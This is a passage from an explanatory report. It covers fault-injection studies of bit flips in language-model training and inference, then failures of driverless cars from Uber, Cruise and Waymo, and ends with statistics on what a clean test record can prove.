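Xia and colleagues tested how these differences affect training. They used two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M, with 135 and 124 million weights. In each run, they picked one kind of calculation in one layer and corrupted its output on one GPU during 1% of the training steps. Each time, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They then compared the loss L with that of a fault-free run at the same step t:

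largest deviation = max [L_fault(t) − L_clean(t)],

final deviation = L_fault(T) − L_clean(T),

where T is the last step. Repeated fault-free runs also differed slightly, by up to 0.0005 in final loss, so they looked for deviations larger than that.

Corrupted attention values and feed-forward outputs caused the biggest immediate jumps in loss, but these faded as training continued. Corrupted queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, yet left the largest deviation at the end. Errors in normalization outputs also caused lasting damage. The pattern was the same when the researchers injected faults in only 0.1% of steps, used a different layer, or corrupted 1% of each output instead of a fixed number of entries.

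The example with 2 and 4 shows why errors in queries and keys are hard to see. They make the model draw on the wrong tokens, but the resulting numbers look normal. Xia and colleagues think this misdirected attention keeps influencing later updates. Training software also usually shrinks abnormally large gradients, so an obvious error may do less lasting harm than a gradient of normal size that points the wrong way.

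Errors in gradients followed a different pattern. The forward pass calculates the model's predictions and loss, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the gradients. Xia and colleagues found that corrupting most of the calculations in the backward pass led to similarly large deviations. The size of the gradients mattered more than which calculation they corrupted. A gradient of 0.000001 has the exponent 107, or 01101011 in binary, so its bit 4 is 0 and a flip multiplies the gradient by 65,536. In 0.01 the same bit is 1, so a flip makes the number smaller.

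The researchers also trained two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, with 813 injections in each run. Corrupting ten numbers per injection raised the final loss by 0.017 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen, while corrupting 100,000 per injection made training break down completely.

### Brief faults on a single GPU

Altenbernd and colleagues injected much smaller errors. They flipped one bit in an input to the GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions and restored it immediately afterwards. Most of their tests used a model with 60 million weights and injected faults in about one of every ten steps, which imitates a defect that comes and goes.

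Only flips of exponent bits had a measurable effect. In the first test, flipping exponent bits 0, 1 or 2, which changes a number by a factor of at most 16, made no clear difference. Flipping bits 3 and 4 raised the loss, and flipping bits 5 to 7 produced NaNs. Nearly all the increases in loss came from faults in the backward pass. Some flips in the forward pass produced attention scores as high as 3 × 10^20, but the loss soon returned to normal.

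This doesn't necessarily contradict the lasting damage that Xia and colleagues found from corrupting queries and keys, because they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time and could detect a change of 0.0005 in the final loss. In Altenbernd and colleagues' tests, the loss of healthy models varied by about 0.006 between random starting points, so an effect of 0.002 would have been too small to detect. They did find that the weights drifted away from those of the fault-free model in every run, even when the loss looked normal.

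They also found that a common safety measure, gradient clipping, can go wrong. The software measures the overall size of the gradient, ‖g‖, and if it exceeds a limit τ, computes

clipped gradient = g × τ / ‖g‖.

The gradient's size in these runs was normally about 2, and the clipping limit was 1. Some faults raised the size to as much as 10^19. Clipping then divides all the gradients by that size, which prevents a disastrous update but also keeps the model from learning from the correct ones. If the size is infinite, every clipped gradient becomes zero. In a large cluster, where GPUs combine their gradients, one faulty GPU could waste the whole cluster's work for that step.

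Training without clipping was worse. The optimizer, the part of the software that updates the weights, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its usual gradient size. One enormous gradient made this estimate infinite, so the updates became zero and training stalled.

The damage depended strongly on how often the fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults and

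- 7.38 with a fault at every step,
- 4.77 with a fault in one step out of 10,
- 4.33 with a fault in one step out of 100,
- 4.30 with a fault in one step out of 1,000.

Even rare faults can slow training if they hit a sensitive calculation. In a longer test, Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the two most vulnerable multiplications about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the model was 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind a healthy one, a loss of about 30 to 40 steps per fault.

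### Faults that stay in the chip

To study lasting defects, Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong numbers. One defect flipped the same bit in small square patches of a table, while another corrupted whole rows. The researchers then reproduced such patterns during 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights.

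They measured the finished models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A healthy version of the smaller model had a perplexity of 28.54, about the same uncertainty as choosing between 28.5 equally likely tokens. The table shows the smaller model's results in three number formats. FP8 uses eight bits per number, and "Changed" means perplexity moved by more than 1%.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
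|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because nearly all the models that finished training in it were normal. Training runs in FP8 also crashed most often, so a company that mainly wants to avoid interruptions would rank it last. The researchers attribute the many degraded FP16 models to that format's wider range, but FP16 has fewer exponent bits than bfloat16 and therefore a narrower range. It remains unclear why so many FP16 models were degraded.

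Some runs recovered after a few spikes in the loss. In others, NaNs appeared so often that the software skipped most updates and the loss kept rising. In the cases that were hardest to notice, no NaNs appeared, and the loss either settled slightly above its normal level or looked normal while the weights drifted away from those of a healthy model.

Versions of the larger model whose loss had recovered or never visibly changed still scored lower than healthy versions on two sets of language questions. Ma and colleagues saw little decline of this kind when they fine-tuned models on real defective machines, but their training was much shorter.

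Errors in up to 1% of training steps caused no clear change in perplexity, but errors in 5% of steps did. Even with errors at every step, the median FP16 model had a perplexity of 28.58, almost the same as a model trained without errors. But the worst 5% of these models had perplexities above 192. Faults that began early in training did more damage than later ones.

The type of calculation mattered even more. For each layer, the backward pass computes the gradient of the weights and the gradient of the layer's inputs, which it passes to the previous layer. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm because the software averaged these gradients over 16 GPUs, 15 of which were healthy, and the optimizer smoothed them over many steps. Errors in the input gradients or in the forward pass spread through other calculations before any averaging, and at high fault rates about 60% of those runs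 crashed. Altenbernd and colleagues had only one GPU and so no averaging, which may partly explain why the backward pass was so sensitive in their tests.

### Errors while a model is answering

An error can still spoil a model's answer after training has finished, although the model no longer learns from it. Huang and colleagues built a tool called LLMFI to test this on Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, which have between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights. The thirteen test tasks included multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. In each of ten trials per question, they flipped one bit, either in a weight, to imitate a memory fault, or in a result the model had just computed.

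They also chose when the flip happened, and they split prefill into reading the prompt and producing the first token of the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models, when the fault was in a computed result.

| Task | No fault | While reading the prompt | At the first token | Later in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 76.3 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
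| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 83.7 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 61.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 42.4 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |

The first token is especially vulnerable in multiple-choice tests because it is usually the answer. Once the model has written it, later errors can't change the score. In longer answers, the first few tokens influence everything that follows. In one maths problem, faults at most points did almost no harm, but faults at two tokens made the answer wrong up to 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that such tokens are numbers the model needs for the rest of its calculation.

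Faults in weights hurt performance on programming tasks more than faults in computed results did. A wrong weight stays wrong for the rest of the answer, whereas a wrong result directly affects only one step. Flipping a weight at the first token reduced the programming score from 42.4% to 37.4%. Faults also made DeepSeek switch from English to Chinese in some answers, much as a software bug made Claude produce Thai characters.

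Faults in the top exponent bit again lowered accuracy the most. With those faults, Phi answered only 62.8% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 80.5% to 92.9% for the other bits. Phi's normal score is 84.0%, well below 92.9%, so the results for individual bits are probably noisy.

These tests used FP16, where the worst bit flip multiplies a number by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655. In bfloat16, the same kind of flip would turn 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10^36, and Huang and colleagues found that models recovered from errors worst in that format. Models recovered best when the software stored numbers as small integers, where a single flip can change an eight-bit value by at most 128 steps.

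Flipped bits can ruin a model even when its weights are stored as integers. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each flipped a random 0.03% of the bits in OPT-125M, a small model with eight-bit weights. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 its perplexity rose above 100. When the researchers replayed the flips from some of these trials one at a time, they found single bits that could ruin the model.

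A fault can also hit a part of the model that isn't needed to answer a question. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. Memory faults did less harm in a mixture-of-experts version of Phi because many hit blocks that weren't in use. The router was very sensitive to faults, but it makes up less than 0.1% of the weights.

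### Why two studies of inference disagree

Huang and colleagues report small accuracy losses, at most about five percentage points on average, while Chai and colleagues got an abnormal outcome from 21.7% of single flips. Much of this gap comes from what each group flipped. Chai and colleagues injected faults into all kinds of GPU instructions, including those that calculate where in memory to find a number. A wrong address often crashes the program, and crashes seem to make up most of the 21.7%. Huang and colleagues flipped only weights and computed results, so their faults couldn't corrupt an address.

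The studies also define failure differently. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as silent corruption, while Huang and colleagues count only changes in the score. Even when any changed token counted, silent corruption was rare for most bits, at around 1% of flips or less. For the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, the rate reached about 24% in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2.

Chai and colleagues also injected several faults in one run. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, eight of them would do so with a probability of

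1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 ≈ 86%.

The measured figure was 85.6%, so faults in the same run seem to have had little influence on one another.

The two studies agree that errors near the end of a model are dangerous because few calculations remain to correct them. In Chai and colleagues' tests, errors in the final layer, which computes the logits, caused wrong output more often than errors in any other component, over 18% of the time in Qwen3-0.6B. Errors in normalization generally did so less than 2% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that faults in the last three or four layers reduced accuracy, though only by one or two points in the example they give.

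Within a layer, the researchers found that faults did the most damage in the step that compresses the feed-forward block's results back to their original length, and the least in the step that expands them. They think expansion spreads an error thinly over many numbers, while compression concentrates it. The real reason may instead be that the compressing step is the last one before the result is added to the token's main list of numbers.

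Huang and colleagues found that early layers were robust, but Chai and colleagues found that the first layer of Llama 3.2-3B was the most vulnerable, with an error rate near 30%. The difference may arise because a wrong address can replace many numbers at once, which would be harder for later layers to correct than a single flipped bit. But the studies also used different models, so this explanation is uncertain.

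The studies also disagree about which tasks are most vulnerable. In Huang and colleagues' tests, faults reduced performance more on programming than on most multiple-choice questions. Chai and colleagues found that performance was fairly robust on maths problems and most fragile on summarizing and predicting long texts. These differences probably reflect scoring as well as difficulty. A model can make a slip in a maths solution and still reach the right number, whereas a fault has many more chances to change something in a long text.

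### How realistic are injected faults?

Injection experiments measure what happens after an error occurs, so they can't show how often errors occur in real use. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests, well above the rates companies report for large training runs. But high rates are realistic for a single defective chip, since some of the faulty GPUs described earlier gave a wrong result every time they repeated certain calculations. To estimate the risk for a cluster, an engineer would have to combine the injection results with figures on how many chips are defective and how often they fail.

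Single bit flips may also poorly imitate real defects. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a modern GPU for over three million simulator hours. Single flips made up a minority of the corrupted numbers. Other faults flipped several bits, set the number to zero, or produced infinity or NaN. Huang and colleagues found that two flips in the same weight lowered Phi's average score from 64.0% to 61.9%, so tests with single flips may understate the harm. Even Tyagi and colleagues, who took their error patterns from simulated circuits, weighted single flips more heavily than multiple ones.

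The location of the injected faults may be unrealistic too. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors only into matrix multiplication, in bfloat16. They note that checks on matrix multiplication mostly missed the errors on Ma and colleagues' defective machines, which suggests that those defects were elsewhere. The four ByteDance GPUs that multiplied matrices wrongly in other formats all gave correct results in bfloat16.

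It is also unclear how well these results apply to the largest models. The biggest model in the training experiments had 1.3 billion weights, and the biggest in the inference experiments had 41.9 billion. Size had no consistent effect within that range. In Chai and colleagues' tests of individual components, the larger versions of GPT-2 and Qwen3 were less vulnerable, but the larger Llama 3.2 was more vulnerable. Tyagi and colleagues found slightly more silent damage in the larger of their two models.

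Large training runs average gradients over thousands of GPUs, which dilutes small errors more than averaging over 16 does but doesn't make the worst ones harmless. A corrupted value of 3.4 × 10^36 divided by 16,000 GPUs is still about 2 × 10^32, and infinity divided by 16,000 is still infinity.

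## How have unusual road conditions exposed faults in driverless cars?

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found serious faults in how the software responded. The software ran as its designers had written it, but they hadn't properly planned for this situation.

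A driverless car's software repeats three steps many times a second. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position and a label such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path and speed for the car.

### How Uber's software lost a pedestrian's path

To predict where someone is walking, the software needs at least two positions, because it can't calculate speed from one. If a woman is 8 metres to the side of the car's path and 6.6 metres from it one second later, she is moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in a little under five seconds.

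According to the NTSB, Uber's software switched its label for Herzberg several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then used standard assumptions, for example that an unknown object stands still or that a bicycle continues along its lane. None of these assumptions implied that she was crossing the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

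The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before emergency braking could begin, which left 0.2 seconds. The designers had added this delay because false alarms had been making the car brake needlessly.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the delay. The original fault would have been easy to miss in ordinary traffic. If a parked car's label changed from "vehicle" to "other", the software would lose its earlier positions too, but would still be right to assume that the car would stay still.

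### Pulling over after a collision

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is usually sensible. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, so its list of objects did not include anyone under the car.

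In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

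### A courtesy rule and a stopped school bus

Most of the recent American cases involve Waymo, a sister company of Google and the clear leader in robotaxis according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The evidence is weaker than in the Uber case because much of it comes from recall reports that Waymo itself wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect empty in its reports on school buses, flooding and freeway construction, although other parts of the reports explain some of what happened.

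The school-bus recall is the clearest example of a latent fault. Waymo's software has features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that these features began to cause trouble only when a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the road, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

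The older features had no firm rule giving priority to a stopped school bus. This caused no known harm until the software used the new predictions around a stopped bus. An engineer who checked only the changed part of the software could easily have missed the problem, because the rule was missing from a different part.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had gone back in. Police and other authorities issued 12 citations for the same behaviour between September 25 and November 14. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The new software prioritises staying still for a school bus over clearing the way. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

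The update may not have solved the whole problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Several faults may produce the same symptom. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's original investigation in 2025, the car approached the bus from a side street and passed in front of it, so it had to recognise the bus from an awkward angle.

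### Slowing down for a flood without stopping

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but didn't stop. Entering such water can cause a loss of control. Waymo described the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) places it in San Antonio.

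The car perceived the water well enough to identify the danger, but then chose the wrong response. Slowing down is a good response to a shallow puddle, so the same behaviour would have looked correct on most wet roads. The fault became visible only when the water was too deep on a high-speed road. Waymo limited the recall to higher-speed roads, which suggests that its cars already responded differently on slower ones, but the report doesn't give the reason.

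Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This made the trigger less likely but left the fault in the software. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy for the 3,791 cars.

This kind of restriction works only if someone can predict where streets will flood. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first restrictions had probably missed some floods.

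### Cones, closed ramps and rolling roadblocks

Construction zones on freeways caused Waymo more lasting trouble. The table shows the incidents it counted in its recalls of June and November 2026.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Place | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Phoenix | Drove past signs that closed a ramp |
| May 18 | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones into a closed lane |
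| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Not given | Entered or drove in closed lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Probably Route 101 near Burlingame, California | Entered closed lanes |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two reasons for the spring incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo joins the two reasons with "and/or", so it isn't clear how many of the Bay Area cars had each problem.

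The right repair depends on whether the software failed to recognise the cones or recognised them and still planned a path between them. Planning software commonly compares possible paths by adding up penalties. If staying behind an erratic truck carries a penalty of 8 and driving between two cones carries a penalty of 5, the software will choose the closed lane even if it has identified every cone correctly. Better recognition of cones wouldn't change that choice. A higher penalty for driving between them could, but only if the software recognises the cones.

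Such an incident can alarm passengers. In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights. It eventually left the freeway and entered a residential area.

Waymo took its cars off freeways after the May incidents and began to update 3,871 of them on June 16. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its procedures for avoiding planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began to return to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car received the update.

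The problem had returned by autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 10, another Waymo tried to pass police running a traffic break on Interstate 280.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back from an accident or debris ahead. No sign announces the manoeuvre, and a weaving police car leaves gaps that another car could fit through. A human driver who has never seen a traffic break will usually guess that the police don't want anyone to overtake. But a Waymo robotaxi in a traffic break briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

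On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV stressed that the incidents had happened after Waymo's earlier corrections. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every market. Waymo also recalled 4,488 cars, and still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month.

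The counts aren't enough to tell whether the June update helped. Waymo listed 13 incidents over about five and a half weeks in spring and 11 over a similar period in autumn, but its fleet had grown in between. The June report also mentions "other events" without giving a number. Comparing the two periods would require a full count of incidents and the number of freeway miles driven in each.

### When a police officer disappears from view

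On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall of the same size, over how its cars behave at intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the fullest account, but it is a mocking article on a car-enthusiast site, so its details may be unreliable. It says that on May 8, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer and the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. An NHTSA crash report (2026) describes a similar collision in Austin that month, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries, though it may not be the same one.

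If AutoSpies is right, the fault resembles the one in Uber's car, because both cars stopped using information they still needed. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed, and Waymo's software apparently stopped applying an officer's instruction when the car lost sight of the officer. Tests in which the officer stays in full view would not reveal Waymo's fault. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, before the recall became public.

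### Why a whole fleet can stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped in the road and made the congestion worse. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they sent so many requests at around the same time that a backlog built up and some cars had to wait.

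A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 remote staff, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every ten hours, which adds up to fewer than two requests a minute. In a power cut, each car asks after every 15 minutes of driving, so about 67 requests arrive in the first minute. The queue then grows until enough cars are standing still to bring the rate down to what the staff can handle:

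600 moving cars / 15 minutes = 40 requests a minute.

The other 400 cars are waiting, each for about ten minutes, for an answer. If the company doubles its fleet without hiring more staff, 600 cars will still be moving and 1,400 will be waiting. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and was now adapting them to its current scale. It also planned to alert the cars when an area has lost power, so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation.

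The remote staff were there to make each car safer, and the arrangement works well when one car needs help. The fault was the assumption that only a few cars would need help at the same time. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, because one event affects many components that could normally replace one another. The company can send another robotaxi if one breaks down, but not if every robotaxi in the area is waiting for the same remote team.

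Average downtime can hide the risk of a whole fleet stopping at once. If a fault stops each of 1,000 cars independently for 0.1% of the time, about one car will be standing still at any moment, and most people won't notice. A condition that stops all 1,000 cars together for 0.1% of the time produces the same average, but the whole fleet blocks the streets for almost nine hours a year.

People who learned to drive separately will respond to a line of cones in somewhat different ways. Driverless cars with the same software and similar sensors are likely to make the same mistake, as the seven that entered closed lanes on a single day in May seem to have done. A company that finds a fault in one car therefore has to assume that all of them have it. In its recall reports on school buses, floods and freeways, Waymo said that 100% of the recalled equipment had the defect.

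Several of the large stoppages of 2026 were deliberate. Waymo suspended service in Texas and Georgia because of floods, and withdrew from freeways twice because of construction zones. CBS News mentions that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, but doesn't explain how. Shared software makes repairs faster. Waymo could restrict all 3,791 cars within a day of the flood in San Antonio, which would be impossible with the same number of human drivers.

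### Are these faults or missing abilities?

Someone could object that a car that doesn't understand a traffic break isn't broken, but just hasn't learned to handle one yet, like a new driver. Hogan takes roughly this view, arguing that driving is a social activity in which people constantly improvise, and that companies will have to encounter and solve these situations one at a time. Waymo sometimes describes its problems in a similar way, and called the flood problem "an area of improvement" in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK.

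In their work on dependability theory, Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by its intended function and count developers' omissions as faults. If a company offers rides on freeways, coping with closed lanes is part of the service, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The designers' failure to provide for closed lanes is then a fault, and a line of cones closing a lane triggers it.

The objection also doesn't fit several of these cases well. Uber's software had Herzberg's earlier positions but discarded them. The school-bus fault made Waymo's cars drive on after they had correctly stopped, and the car in San Antonio had detected the water. These systems already had much of the ability they needed, but another part of the design overrode it or left it unused. The objection fits the traffic break and the closed ramps in Phoenix better, because there the software seems not to have recognized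 the situation at all.

Still, the broad definition needs a limit, or every car that can't drive through a forest would be faulty. In practice, a car only has to handle the roads and conditions in which its company has approved it to drive. If a robotaxi never enters freeways, not being able to drive on them isn't a failure. So when Waymo took its cars off freeways, it stopped the failures partly by narrowing what counts as correct service.

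The difference also affects the kind of repair to expect. Engineers can correct a wrong priority between two existing rules and then retest that case. Teaching software to interpret an improvised police signal is more open-ended, and a system may pass one version of the test and fail the next. That may be partly why the freeway problem returned after the June update. Until engineers solve it, they also need ways to search for such situations before passengers encounter them.

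### How often do these cars crash?

These faults don't show that robotaxis crash more often than people do. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An older study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Both companies have an interest in the results, although Swiss Re also has good reason to want accurate numbers.

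The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. This finding supports the company's claim that its cars are improving, but it doesn't show how they compare with human drivers.

Raw crash counts give a very different impression. *California to Waymo* (2026), an article in the truckers' trade magazine Land Line, cites a state database of 572 California crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026, up to November 19. Waymo cars were involved in 536 of them, or 94%, but Waymo also operates most of the robotaxis. The count includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo, and it doesn't account for miles driven. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. If the cars' total mileage had quadrupled, for example, the accident rate per mile would have fallen by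 25%.

A comparison with human drivers also depends on where each group drives. A driverless fleet that stays off freeways and out of flood-prone areas avoids some of the conditions that people drive in. Researchers have to compare its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads and in similar weather, or the restrictions will make the software look better than it is.

Crash rates also leave out most of the failures in the recalls. The 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 caused no collisions, so they don't count toward the crash rate, and neither does a robotaxi blocking a dark intersection. Waymo told IBTimes UK in May that it provided over half a million trips a week. At that pace, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, because many trips never use a freeway, and the rate per trip past roadworks must be higher still.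 Waymo's recall reports don't give the rate that matters to a construction crew behind the cones, which is how often a car that reaches the closure drives into it.

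## Why does testing miss these faults, and what can a clean test record prove?

A chatbot that answers all 10,000 test requests correctly could still fail on 3,000 requests a day if it serves ten million a day. A clean test record shows only that failures are probably rarer than some limit, which depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the chatbot fails on a request picked at random from those that users send. The chance that n independent tests produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out every value of p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of

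(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a service with ten million requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
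| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The chatbot may fail less often than the upper bound, or never. But a chatbot that fails 3,000 times a day would pass all 10,000 tests about one time in 20, and one that fails 1,000 times a day would pass them more than a third of the time.

The tests must also be independent. If the company runs 100 prompts 100 times each, it has 10,000 results but only 100 different prompts. Repeating a prompt helps find faults that depend on timing or random choices, but it adds almost nothing if the fault depends on the wording. In that case, the bound is closer to 3 in 100.

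### How a rare trigger slips through

If a fault's trigger occurs in a fraction q of the tests and leads to a failure in a fraction r of those cases, the chance of missing the fault in n tests is

(1 − q × r)^n.

Take a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 requests and causes a failure one time in ten. The failure rate is one in 100,000, and 10,000 random tests will miss the fault with a probability of

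(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 90%.

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 requests and causes an AI system to fail 10% of the time it appears. If a company tests the system on 10,000 random requests, there is a 37% chance that the trigger won't appear at all. If it does appear, it will usually do so only once or twice, and the system will usually still answer correctly. The company would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, but only 29 if its engineers already knew the trigger and could produce it at will. At ten million requests a day, users would encounter the failure about 100 times a day.

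If the test environment never produces the trigger, testing will miss the fault however many tests the company runs. A tester who finishes every conversation within five minutes will never expose a fault that appears only after an hour's pause, such as the caching bug in Claude Code.

### When users do things that testers didn't

A system's operational profile is the set of inputs and conditions it meets in use, together with how often each occurs. The rule of three gives a bound for real use only if the tests follow the same profile. Suppose a fault spoils one in 1,000 very long conversations, and 1% of conversations are very long, so the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. Testers who copy that proportion in 30,000 test conversations will probably see no failures and conclude, correctly, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If 20% of users' conversations are very long a year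 later, the failure rate will have risen to one in 5,000, twice the testers' bound.

This happened with the IBM operating system whose faults Chillarege and Bassin classified by trigger. Their 2,770 faults show when each trigger mattered most:

| Trigger | When failures were most common |
|---|---|
| Starting or restarting the system | Immediately after release |
| Running customers' older programs | Very early |
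| Working with other new products | Almost a year later |
| Heavy load | In the second year |
| Changes of hardware | Well into the second year |

Chillarege and Bassin infer that customers didn't push IBM's operating system to its limits until the second year, and that many of them upgraded their hardware around the same time. Some of the other products that exposed faults probably didn't exist when IBM tested the system, so no test before release could have included them.

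Only about a quarter of the 2,770 faults had triggers that belong to tests of the whole system, such as heavy load or an unusual mix of hardware. A design review, a code inspection or a test of individual functions could in principle have covered the rest. These figures come from a single product, and someone had to judge each trigger from a customer's report, but they suggest that ordinary gaps in checking let through more faults than unusual conditions did.

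The operational profile also differs between customers. Chillarege and Bassin note that a situation rare for most customers can be common for a few. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They add that nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to convert a test result from one to the other.

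### Why testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far lower than anyone can confirm by testing. Littlewood and Strigini often saw a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They calculate that even a critical system that just meets this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

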